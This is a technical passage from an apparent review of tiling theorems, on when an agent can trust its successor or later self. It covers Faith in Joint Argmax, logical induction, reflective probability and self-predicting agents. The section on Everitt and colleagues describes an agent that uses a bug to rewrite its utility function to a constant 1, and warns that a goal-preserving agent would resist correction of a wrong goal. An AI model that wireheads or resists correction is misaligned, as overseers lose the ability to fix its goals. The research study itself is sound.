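An earlier version of the theorem requires the best response at one observation to stay the same whatever the agent does at another. That excludes the button example, because the best press always depends on the other press. Action Coordination is less strict. If the agent assigns probability 0.5 to its other press being green, it values green at $5 and red at $2.50. Green then looks best on its own and also belongs to the best pair, so Action Coordination holds.

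This agent will press green both times and get $10. But before the first press, it values an unrigged green press at $5 and a rigged one at $10, so it still chooses to rig the second press. It does this because it violates Faith in Joint Argmax.

### Valuing a choice the parent doesn't know

Faith in Joint Argmax requires the parent to value "whatever the successor's maximisation selects" at least as highly as the best action the parent can name.

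Suppose the parent leaves the successor alone, and the successor will choose between two actions. The parent expects a utility of 8 if the successor picks the first action and 4 if it picks the second. The parent knows that the successor will pick whichever action has the higher expected utility. By the parent's own estimates that is the first action, but it is unsure how the successor's calculation will turn out and gives each choice a probability of 0.5. It therefore values the successor's choice at 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.

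Hard-coding the first action is worth 8 to the parent, so it modifies the successor. If the successor calculates correctly, it would have picked that action anyway, so the modification achieves nothing. The parent would still give up to 2 units of utility to make it.

Demski and colleagues criticise the assumption for this reason. The agent must know both that an argmax selects the best option and how much that option is worth, or else overestimate its worth. They call this requirement almost a violation of the Vingean principle and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

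The word "almost" is unwarranted for an agent whose probabilities are coherent. By the law of total expectation, V(a) is the average of V(a, k) over the actions k that the successor might choose, weighted by their probabilities given a. An average can't exceed its largest term. But together with Action Coordination and Knowledge of the Decision Procedure, Faith in Joint Argmax requires V(a), for some a, to equal the value of the best pair. This is possible only if the parent is certain, given a, that the successor will choose an action that reaches this value. The parent must therefore be certain which action the successor will take, unless several actions reach it. A coherent parent also can't satisfy the assumption by overestimating, since its estimate would have to exceed every term in the average.

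### Allowing a small error

One way to weaken the assumption is to let it fail by a small amount, ε. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* does this. It is an unreviewed note on the personal website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student who gives only a first name. The weaker assumption is

maxₐ V(a, J) ≥ maxₖ maxₐ V(a, k) − ε.

The proof uses the original assumption only in step 4, and the other steps are equalities. The error in the conclusion is therefore no larger than the error in the assumption, so V(m) ≤ maxₐ V(a) + ε. In the example above, the parent values the best named action at 8 and the unknown choice at 6, so ε is 2. To the parent, a modification can look at most 2 better than leaving the successor alone, and hard-coding the first action looks exactly 2 better.

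This also weakens any threshold guarantee the parent derives from trust. If some modification would bring expected utility to t, leaving the successor unmodified has an expected utility of at least t − ε.

The bound must cover every modification the parent could make. If the error were 0.01 for 999 modifications and 2 for the last one, the parent could choose the last one. Ed therefore defines ε as the largest error over all the relevant pairs of observations. The parent's preference for modification disappears only if this error shrinks to zero.

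For a given ε, the weaker assumption allows the parent more ignorance about the successor's action when the options differ less in value. Suppose the best pair is worth at least Δ more than any other, and that the other assumptions hold exactly. By the averaging argument, the parent must then give the successor's best action a probability of at least 1 − ε/Δ. With values of 8 and 4, Δ is 4, so an ε of 0.1 requires a probability of at least 0.975. With values of 8 and 7.9, the error can't exceed 0.1 even if the parent has no idea which action the successor will choose.

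Ed also studies an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from its payoffs. Under certain conditions, its average error tends to zero. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, errors in Action Coordination and in Knowledge of the Decision Procedure also add terms to the bound.

But the average error can tend to zero even if large errors keep occurring. Suppose the error is 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all others. After 10,000 rounds there have been 100 errors, for an average of 0.01, and more will always follow. A single bad round is enough for the agent to make an irreversible modification. To prevent this, it would need a bound on the error in every round in which it can modify its successor.

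One version of the learning result assumes that the agent's response at one observation carries no information about its response at another. Another version avoids this assumption by having the agent commit to trying every relevant pair of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. Ed accepts that an agent making a single decision cannot use this method. This rules the method out for a parent that builds only one successor.

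### A forced action and a chosen one

Fine-Grained Fairness can fail if the successor's choice is evidence about the world. Suppose again that the successor runs a model of the river overnight, and that the model's possible results have the same probabilities and utilities as the gauge readings. If the parent learned that the successor would keep the gate shut, it would expect a utility of 10, because the successor does so only when the model predicts a low river. Forcing the gate shut in advance has an expected utility of only 6.5. Fine-Grained Fairness requires these two figures to be equal.

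A parent that relied on this assumption would assign a value of 10 to forcing the gate shut and 8.6 to leaving the successor alone. It would therefore force the gate shut, a modification that is really worth 6.5. Without the assumption, the parent correctly leaves the successor alone, although this does not follow from Theorem 3.

Before the paper appeared, a critic raised a related problem in a discussion of Demski's August 2024 defence of open-minded UDT. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* explains that this proposal lets an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The critic compared a human programming a machine to take some action with a far more capable version of the machine choosing that action 1,000 years later. The critic expected the human's decision to correlate mostly with those of other humans, and the machine's with those of other advanced machines.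 If so, forcing the action in advance and choosing it later could have different consequences for what other agents do.

Demski agreed that ruling this out required a big assumption, but replied that every tiling argument depends on assumptions, so the useful question is under what conditions a design tiles. He regards such theorems as checks that a decision theory behaves sensibly in easy cases. If UDT failed to tile outside those cases but still chose its successors reasonably, he would count that as a success.

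This is a reasonable standard for a decision theory, but a parent that wants a guarantee must also show that the assumptions hold for its own successor, or bound the loss if they don't. According to MATS, a research mentoring programme, Demski has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority and now studies when one agent that updates should trust another.

### Agents that rewrite their policy or their goal

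An earlier theorem allows much larger modifications. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that update on their observations. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and chooses either its policy or its utility function for the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps.

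Whether the agent uses this power safely depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Type of agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy expected to act after a modification | Attitude to modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either the present or the future one | Wants to change its goal |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | Makes only harmless changes |

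Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it change its utility function to one that gives 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent makes this change because it judges the future by the utility function it will have then. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, its total utility is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible value. The agent then has no reason to play chess well.

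The ignorant agent evaluates the future as if its present policy would continue after any modification. A change that would ruin its play therefore looks no worse than no change, so the agent might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that a version of itself content with any result would win fewer games. It still wants to win, so it leaves its utility function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, adopting that policy would lower its expected utility now, so it chooses another. The result covers only the situations that the agent's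 actions lead to, so a later policy may be bad in situations that the agent's earlier choices have ruled out.

Like Demski and colleagues, they need a fairness assumption. The agent's modifications can affect its utility and its beliefs about what it will observe only through the actions it takes in the world. The environment also responds only to what has already happened, so it can't contain a predictor that rewards the agent for what it would have done in another branch. This rules out counterfactual mugging, and the agent loses nothing by updating.

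This theorem lets the agent replace its whole policy, which Limited Self-Modification forbids. But the agent must value each policy by its exact expected utility, accounting for everything the policy would do and every later modification it would make. As with UDT 1.1, this conflicts with the Vingean principle. Someone who already knows that a successor is a realistic agent with an optimal policy could use the theorem to predict that the successor will preserve its goal. The theorem doesn't explain how a less capable parent could establish that the successor's policy is optimal.

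Preserving the original goal is also a drawback if that goal is wrong, because a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it. The agent may not preserve every feature its designers want, either. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may turn itself into one that doesn't explore. That would be a problem for Ed's method of repeated trials, which depends on the agent keeping its commitment to explore.

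## When the successor knows more by computing more

Most of the arguments so far assume that the parent's probabilities obey the laws of probability. This idealisation is harmless when the successor knows more because it has read a gauge, but not when it knows more because it has finished a calculation. In that case, the idealisation implies that the parent already knows the result, so the successor's calculation would tell it nothing new.

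Suppose a lock has ten settings, 0 to 9, and opens only at the 87,653rd digit of π. Opening it is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. The parent has no time to work out the digit, so it gives each possible digit a probability of 0.1. The successor will calculate the digit and set the lock to it. This looks like the lock whose code was on a card. The successor gets 1 whatever the digit is, so its expected utility should be 1.

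### Why the averaging step can fail

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses this digit to show why a coherent reasoner cannot have such probabilities. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "the digit is 7" follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A coherent parent is therefore as sure that the digit is 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, and has nothing to learn from the successor.

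A parent that gives each digit a probability of 0.1 is therefore already breaking the laws of probability, and it may break the law of total expectation too. It might have checked the successor's program separately for each digit and found an expected utility of 1 each time, but not yet combined the ten results. Its overall estimate for the successor could then still be 0.6, which is below a threshold t of 0.9 even though the estimate for every digit is above it. The parent could correct the mistake once it noticed it, but noticing also takes computation.

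The threshold theorem averages over branches, and the ten digits give it a clear list of them. When a successor spends a month improving a model of the river, it proves some lemmas, abandons some methods and revises thousands of estimates, so the theorem has no clear branches to average over.

### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

The agent could instead average over the beliefs the successor might later have. If the successor is the agent's own later self, the agent needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, and these can lead to contradictions.

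Let G be the sentence "you assign me a probability of less than 30%". A system that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign any probability to G. If it gives G less than 30%, it knows that G is true and should give it 100%. If it gives G 30% or more, it knows that G is false and should give it 0%.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz avoided the contradiction by making the system's self-knowledge slightly vague. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem of 1936, by which a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Their rule is that, for all fractions a and b,

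if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system thus knows each of its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. For G, this leaves one possible value:

- If P(G) were 0.25, the system would be certain that P(G) lay between 0.2 and 0.3. It would be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(G) lay between 0.35 and 0.45. It would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0.
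- If P(G) is 0.3, the system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it never learns on which side of 0.3 it falls. It can give G a probability of 0.3 without contradiction.

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem and shows that suitable probabilities exist, but not how to compute them. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in his post about the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. A commenter on the post objected that the paper does not show that the system's language can define these probabilities, which would weaken the claim that the system is reasoning about itself.

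An agent that wants to trust a copy of itself faces a further difficulty. If the system were certain that its probabilities were coherent and obeyed the rule, it could repeat the argument above and conclude that P(G) was exactly 0.3. Since 0.3 is not less than 0.3, it would then conclude that G was false and give it a probability of 0, which contradicts the 0.3. The post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* contains a stronger result. Such a system can be certain of its own coherence, but it cannot give any positive probability to its coherence together with a version of the rule stated in its own language. It therefore cannot come to trust its copy by first becoming confident that the copy is coherent and obeys the rule.

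### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. In his 2013 post *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, Stuart Armstrong considered whether probabilistic reasoners face the same limit. One possible probabilistic version of the theorem is that a system can be certain of "if I give φ a probability of at least 0.9, φ is true" only if it already gives φ a high probability.

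The system just described is a counterexample. Let φ be "0 = 1", to which the system gives a probability of 0. By the rule, it is certain that this probability is below 0.1. It is therefore certain that if it gives "0 = 1" a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1, because it is certain that the condition is false. Yet it gives "0 = 1" a probability of 0. A consistent theory cannot prove the equivalent statement, that if it proves "0 = 1" then 0 = 1, because it would then have proved its own consistency.

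The usual proof fails because each step loses some precision. A system that gives L a probability of at least 0.9 can be certain only that it gives L more than some lower number, such as 0.89 or 0.899. If it gives two statements at least 0.9 each, it may give as little as 0.8 to a statement that follows from both together. These losses add up, so the argument never gets back to the sentence it started from. Commenters on the post wondered whether another proof might work. One answer was that no proof can work if the probabilities that Christiano and his co-authors describe exist, because they violate the theorem.

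Armstrong's observation removes an obstacle to trusting a successor but gives no reason to trust it. In the example, the system is certain only that it does not believe an absurdity. A parent needs to know that the village will probably stay dry when its successor gives a high probability to "opening the gate will keep the village dry".

### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction is a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents on day n means a probability of 0.5 on that day. As the days pass, a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems.

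*Traders* are programs that buy and sell these shares. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount. Polynomial time means, roughly, that the trader's work on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This condition is weaker than the Dutch book standard, which requires that nobody be able to exploit the reasoner. That standard is too strict here because anyone who has calculated the digit of π can win bets against someone who has not.

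To meet the condition, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the efficient traders into one, with a budget that limits each trader's losses. On day n, their algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, the combined trader's total gain never exceeds $1. Suitable prices always exist because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change.

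Suppose an inductor kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for large n. If one digit in ten is a 7, a trader that sold a share every day would gain 10 cents a day on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

A logical inductor also handles sentences like G. The probability it assigns on day n to the sentence "on day n you will assign me a probability of less than 30%" tends to 0.3 as n grows. Traders would buy the share if its price were clearly below 30 cents, because it would be sure to pay, and would sell it if the price were clearly above.

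### What a logical inductor expects of its later self

Let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on be quantities between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can specify one after another. For example, Xₙ might be the utility of a certain action in the agent's nth decision. The axioms must prove that each quantity has exactly one value, but they need not settle what that value is. Let Eₙ be the inductor's expectation on day n, and let m be a later day fixed by a rule, such as 2n or 2ⁿ. The first self-trust theorem is that

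Eₙ[Xₙ] − Eₙ[Eₘ[Xₙ]] tends to 0 as n grows.

In the long run, the inductor does not give a quantity a low estimate that it expects to raise later. The same holds for probabilities.

A threshold guarantee depends on the cases in which the later self's estimate leads it to act, so a second theorem adds weights. Let wₘ be a weight between 0 and 1 that the inductor can calculate from its prices up to day m, by a rule that varies continuously with those prices. Then

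Eₙ[Xₙ × wₘ] − Eₙ[Eₘ[Xₙ] × wₘ] tends to 0 as n grows.

The threshold version concerns statements φₙ and a number p. Let r be 0 if the later probability Pₘ(φₙ) is at most p, and 1 if it is at least p + δₙ. In between, r rises in a straight line. The width δₙ is positive and may shrink towards 0. Counting φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false,

Eₙ[φₙ × r] ≥ p × Eₙ[r] − errorₙ, where errorₙ tends to 0 as n grows.

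Dividing by Eₙ[r] shows, roughly, that if the inductor learned it would later give φ a probability above p, it would now give φ a probability of at least p. Total Trust has the same form, but it applies to every quantity and has no error term. The rough reading fails when Eₙ[r] is tiny. If the error and Eₙ[r] are both 0.001, for example, the division leaves no useful bound, so the theorem guarantees little in cases that the inductor considers very unlikely.

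r has to rise gradually. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day m you will assign me a probability of less than 50%". If the inductor learns that the later probability is at least 0.5, it should give φₙ a probability of 0, because φₙ is then false. A version with a sharp cut-off would instead require a probability of 0.5. The gradual rise avoids this conflict because the later probability of such a sentence ends up extremely close to 0.5, where r is near 0 or still rising.

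### A threshold guarantee in the limit

An agent can use these theorems to recover a version of the threshold theorem. For example, suppose the agent may leave its nth decision to its later self on day m. There is a fixed number of actions, and the utility U(a) of each action a lies between 0 and 1. The later self chooses action a with probability w(a). These probabilities vary continuously with its prices, and w(a) is positive only if the later self then expects a to be worth at least t.

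1. The expected utility of this random choice is the sum of w(a) × U(a) over the actions.
2. By the theorem with weights, the agent's present expectation of each term differs from its expectation of w(a) × Eₘ[U(a)] by an error that tends to 0.
3. The sum of w(a) × Eₘ[U(a)] is at least t, because every action with positive weight has an estimate of at least t and the weights sum to one. Anyone could confirm this by running the calculation, and a logical inductor learns such provable patterns.
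4. So the agent expects at least t from its later self, minus an error that tends to 0.

The agent does not predict an action or need a list of observations. However, U(a) must be the same regardless of how the later self comes to choose a, which excludes cases with predictors. The successor must also be a later stage of the same inductor, because nothing here justifies trusting a different machine.

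The argument gives no guarantee on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on the speed of convergence, and they call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". If the error on day n were 1 divided by the base-10 logarithm of n, it would be 0.5 on day 100 and would not fall to 0.01 until day 10¹⁰⁰. Replacing the prices for the first million days with nonsense would still leave a logical inductor. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process", but a parent with one decision to make today therefore cannot rely on that trust.

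### Trusting one's own choices for a few steps

An agent could also use a logical inductor to choose its actions. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to overcome the difficulties of an earlier theorem about such an agent. In that theorem, the agent picks 0 or 1 each day, whichever has the higher expected utility at its current prices. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of choices. The agent compares continuing as itself with letting another program, B, make the next few choices.

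If an efficient program can compute B's choices in advance, then for any fixed number of steps c, the expected gain from switching to B tends to 0 or becomes negative. For one step, the agent values "the action I will take" as highly as the particular action it will take, and it rates that action at least as highly as B's. For the next step, the agent considers what it will expect tomorrow, when the same comparison will apply. The first self-trust theorem then lets the agent use tomorrow's estimate today.

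The theorem requires a computable utility function in which sufficiently distant choices make arbitrarily little difference. The proof rescales utility so that today's choice still counts. The traders must also be able to see the agent's past actions. Most importantly, the difference between how much the agent values "the action I will take" and how much it values the particular action must shrink to zero, at a rate that an efficient program can bound, even after someone has altered the agent's last c choices.

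That last condition can fail. *Probabilistic Tiling* gives the example of matching pennies, a guessing game, against an opponent who always predicts the agent's choice. If the agent works out what the other choice would have earned, it values heads and tails at 0.5 each, but it values "whatever I choose" at 0.

The number of steps, c, must stay fixed because there are 2ᶜ possible altered histories and each adds a condition, so c = 20 gives more than a million. If c grew with time, new conditions would keep being added, and there might never be a day when all of them held closely enough. The restriction on B is also severe, because B cannot react to the environment or consult the agent's prices. The agent therefore learns to prefer itself only to rivals whose moves it could work out beforehand.

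To compare sequences of actions, the theorem inserts each sequence into a formula for utility. This treats the actions as free interventions, as causal decision theory does, and leaves out environments that respond to predictions of the agent. The alternative is to condition on the actions, using E[U | A] = E[U × A] / P(A), where A counts as 1 if the agent takes them and 0 otherwise. But most long sequences are very unlikely. If P(A) is 0.000001 and the correct expected utility is 0.5, the numerator is 0.0000005, and an error of that size moves the answer to 0 or 1.

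*Probabilistic Tiling* reduces this problem by having the agent look only one action ahead. Even then, an inductor's estimates are reliable only for actions whose daily probabilities sum to infinity. Probabilities of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on meet this condition, but 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do not. The agent could keep the sum infinite by occasionally exploring at random, but then the paper's proof would no longer apply, because it requires the later self to maximise every time.

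### A dispute about conditional trust

*Probabilistic Tiling* considers an agent that chooses both an action and the program that will act next. If its assumptions hold exactly at every step, a maximiser of expected utility keeps choosing maximisers of expected utility. Three of the assumptions are as follows:

- The agent values "the action I will take" as highly as the action it actually takes. This resembles Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent to value an unknown best choice as highly as the best named one.
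- Learning that it will take an action is not bad news about what that action achieves.
- The later maximiser can work out and copy the next move of any rival program. Otherwise an agent that half remembers a dance and earns a reward for performing it might hand control to a program that knows the steps.

The fourth assumption, conditional future trust, is

Eₙ₋₁[Eₙ[U] | φ] = Eₙ₋₁[U | φ],

where φ is "my action is x". The post itself calls this "emphatically false in general". For example, let φ be "the coin landed heads", and let U be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Given heads, the agent expects U to be 1. But if its later self will not see the coin, the agent expects that self's estimate to be 0.5. The two figures agree only if the later self will know whether φ is true.

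A commenter objected that a logical inductor does not become certain of every truth. If a true statement is undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute it, its probability stays below 1 even in the limit. The author replied that the proof needs the assumption only for statements about the agent's own action, which the later self will have settled by day n. This answers the objection, but the author later reported being less confident that conditional future trust held for all such conditions. The proof also uses exact equalities, which an inductor satisfies at best approximately.

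The commenter suggested using Eₙ₋₁[Eₙ[U | φ]] = Eₙ₋₁[U | φ] instead. The author replied that the proof would not work with this equation, because the first agent reasons on the assumption that φ is true, so the condition has to stay outside the later expectation. The equation is also false for ordinary Bayesian agents. Suppose U is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and the chance of rain is 0.5 overall but 0.9 given φ, "the forecast was for rain". Once the agent has seen the weather, it will expect U to be 1 or 0, with or without φ. Today, the average of those later estimates is 0.5, while the expectation of U given φ is 0.9. For a Bayesian agent, the equation becomes correct if the outer expectation is also conditioned on φ.

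### Treating a day's thought as an observation

Demski and colleagues hope to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory, and identify two obstacles. The first is that an updateless agent judges its choices by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They want the agent to act as if it had updated on its later thinking whenever that is an advantage. The second is that the agent needs something to count as an observation. They propose using its full list of beliefs, which in an inductor are prices on sentences, but a sentence stating all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any sentence that has a price today.

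They describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat, *Bayesian logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to such long sentences. It works as follows:

1. For short sentences that the inductor already prices, keep its prices, with some rounding.
2. Given that tomorrow's price list will be Q, let today's probability for any sentence φ be the price that Q gives φ.
3. Choose probabilities for the possible lists so that, for every φ, P(φ) today is the sum of P(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q(φ) over all the lists.

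The third requirement is the averaging condition in Huttegger's test for learning. A day of thinking then counts as a Bayesian update, just as learning tomorrow's prices does. The parent again has a list of branches, and the second requirement is a form of Reflection.

However, the proposal assumes Reflection, and its requirements are too weak. Demski and colleagues point out that the agent could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Whenever prices did change, it would then have to update on an event to which it had assigned probability 0. It would also see no benefit in letting its later self think for longer.

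Another suggested constraint is that the expected value of A + B should equal the sum of the expected values of A and B, even in long sentences. Martín Soto proposed that an agent that believes "φ holds for every x" should believe φ for each particular x to the same extent. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work under computational uncertainty and lead to a better tiling theorem. Soto and Demski had previously added conditions to logical induction that allow a version of updateless decision theory, but that version was not very good and produced no tiling theorem.

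### Agents that predict themselves

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) sets aside limits on computation and studies how an agent should reason when it has to predict its own choices. The agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown computable environment. Ordinary AIXI plans its future actions and assumes it will carry them out. Wyeth's agent chooses only its next action and predicts its later actions the same way it predicts the rest of the world. To make this consistent, Wyeth uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that lets programs reason about other programs that use the same device.

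Self-prediction helps an agent that cannot always control its actions. Wyeth discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that its behaviour goes wrong there.

The disadvantage appears in an example called *Sink or swim*. An agent wants to reach another island and swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose, for illustration, that staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. The agent jumps only if it thinks the probability that it would swim is above 0.5. If it has never jumped, it may think the probability is lower, so it stays and never learns whether it would have swum.

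Wyeth tried to exclude such cases with a *self-trust assumption*, under which the agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ to being in the true environment and continuing to follow its own decision rule. Wyeth's theorem was that, in a deterministic environment, a small enough δ brings the agent's policy arbitrarily close to optimal. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

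*Sink or swim* suggests why a small δ may not be enough. Suppose the agent gives 0.99 to the hypothesis that it will follow its rule, and the rule requires it to stay. Jumping is incompatible with that hypothesis, so conditioning on jumping shifts all the agent's probability to the hypotheses that shared the remaining 0.01. If those predict that the agent will sink, jumping looks worthless and the agent stays, as the rule requires. The result is the same for any δ above 0.

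Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent itself in it. Meulemans et al. call this condition a *grain of truth* and use reflective oracles to construct agents that satisfy it. But an agent on the island could correctly predict every day that it will stay and still be wrong about what it would do in the water. Similarly, a parent that never lets its successor act can predict its own refusals perfectly without learning whether the successor would have done well.
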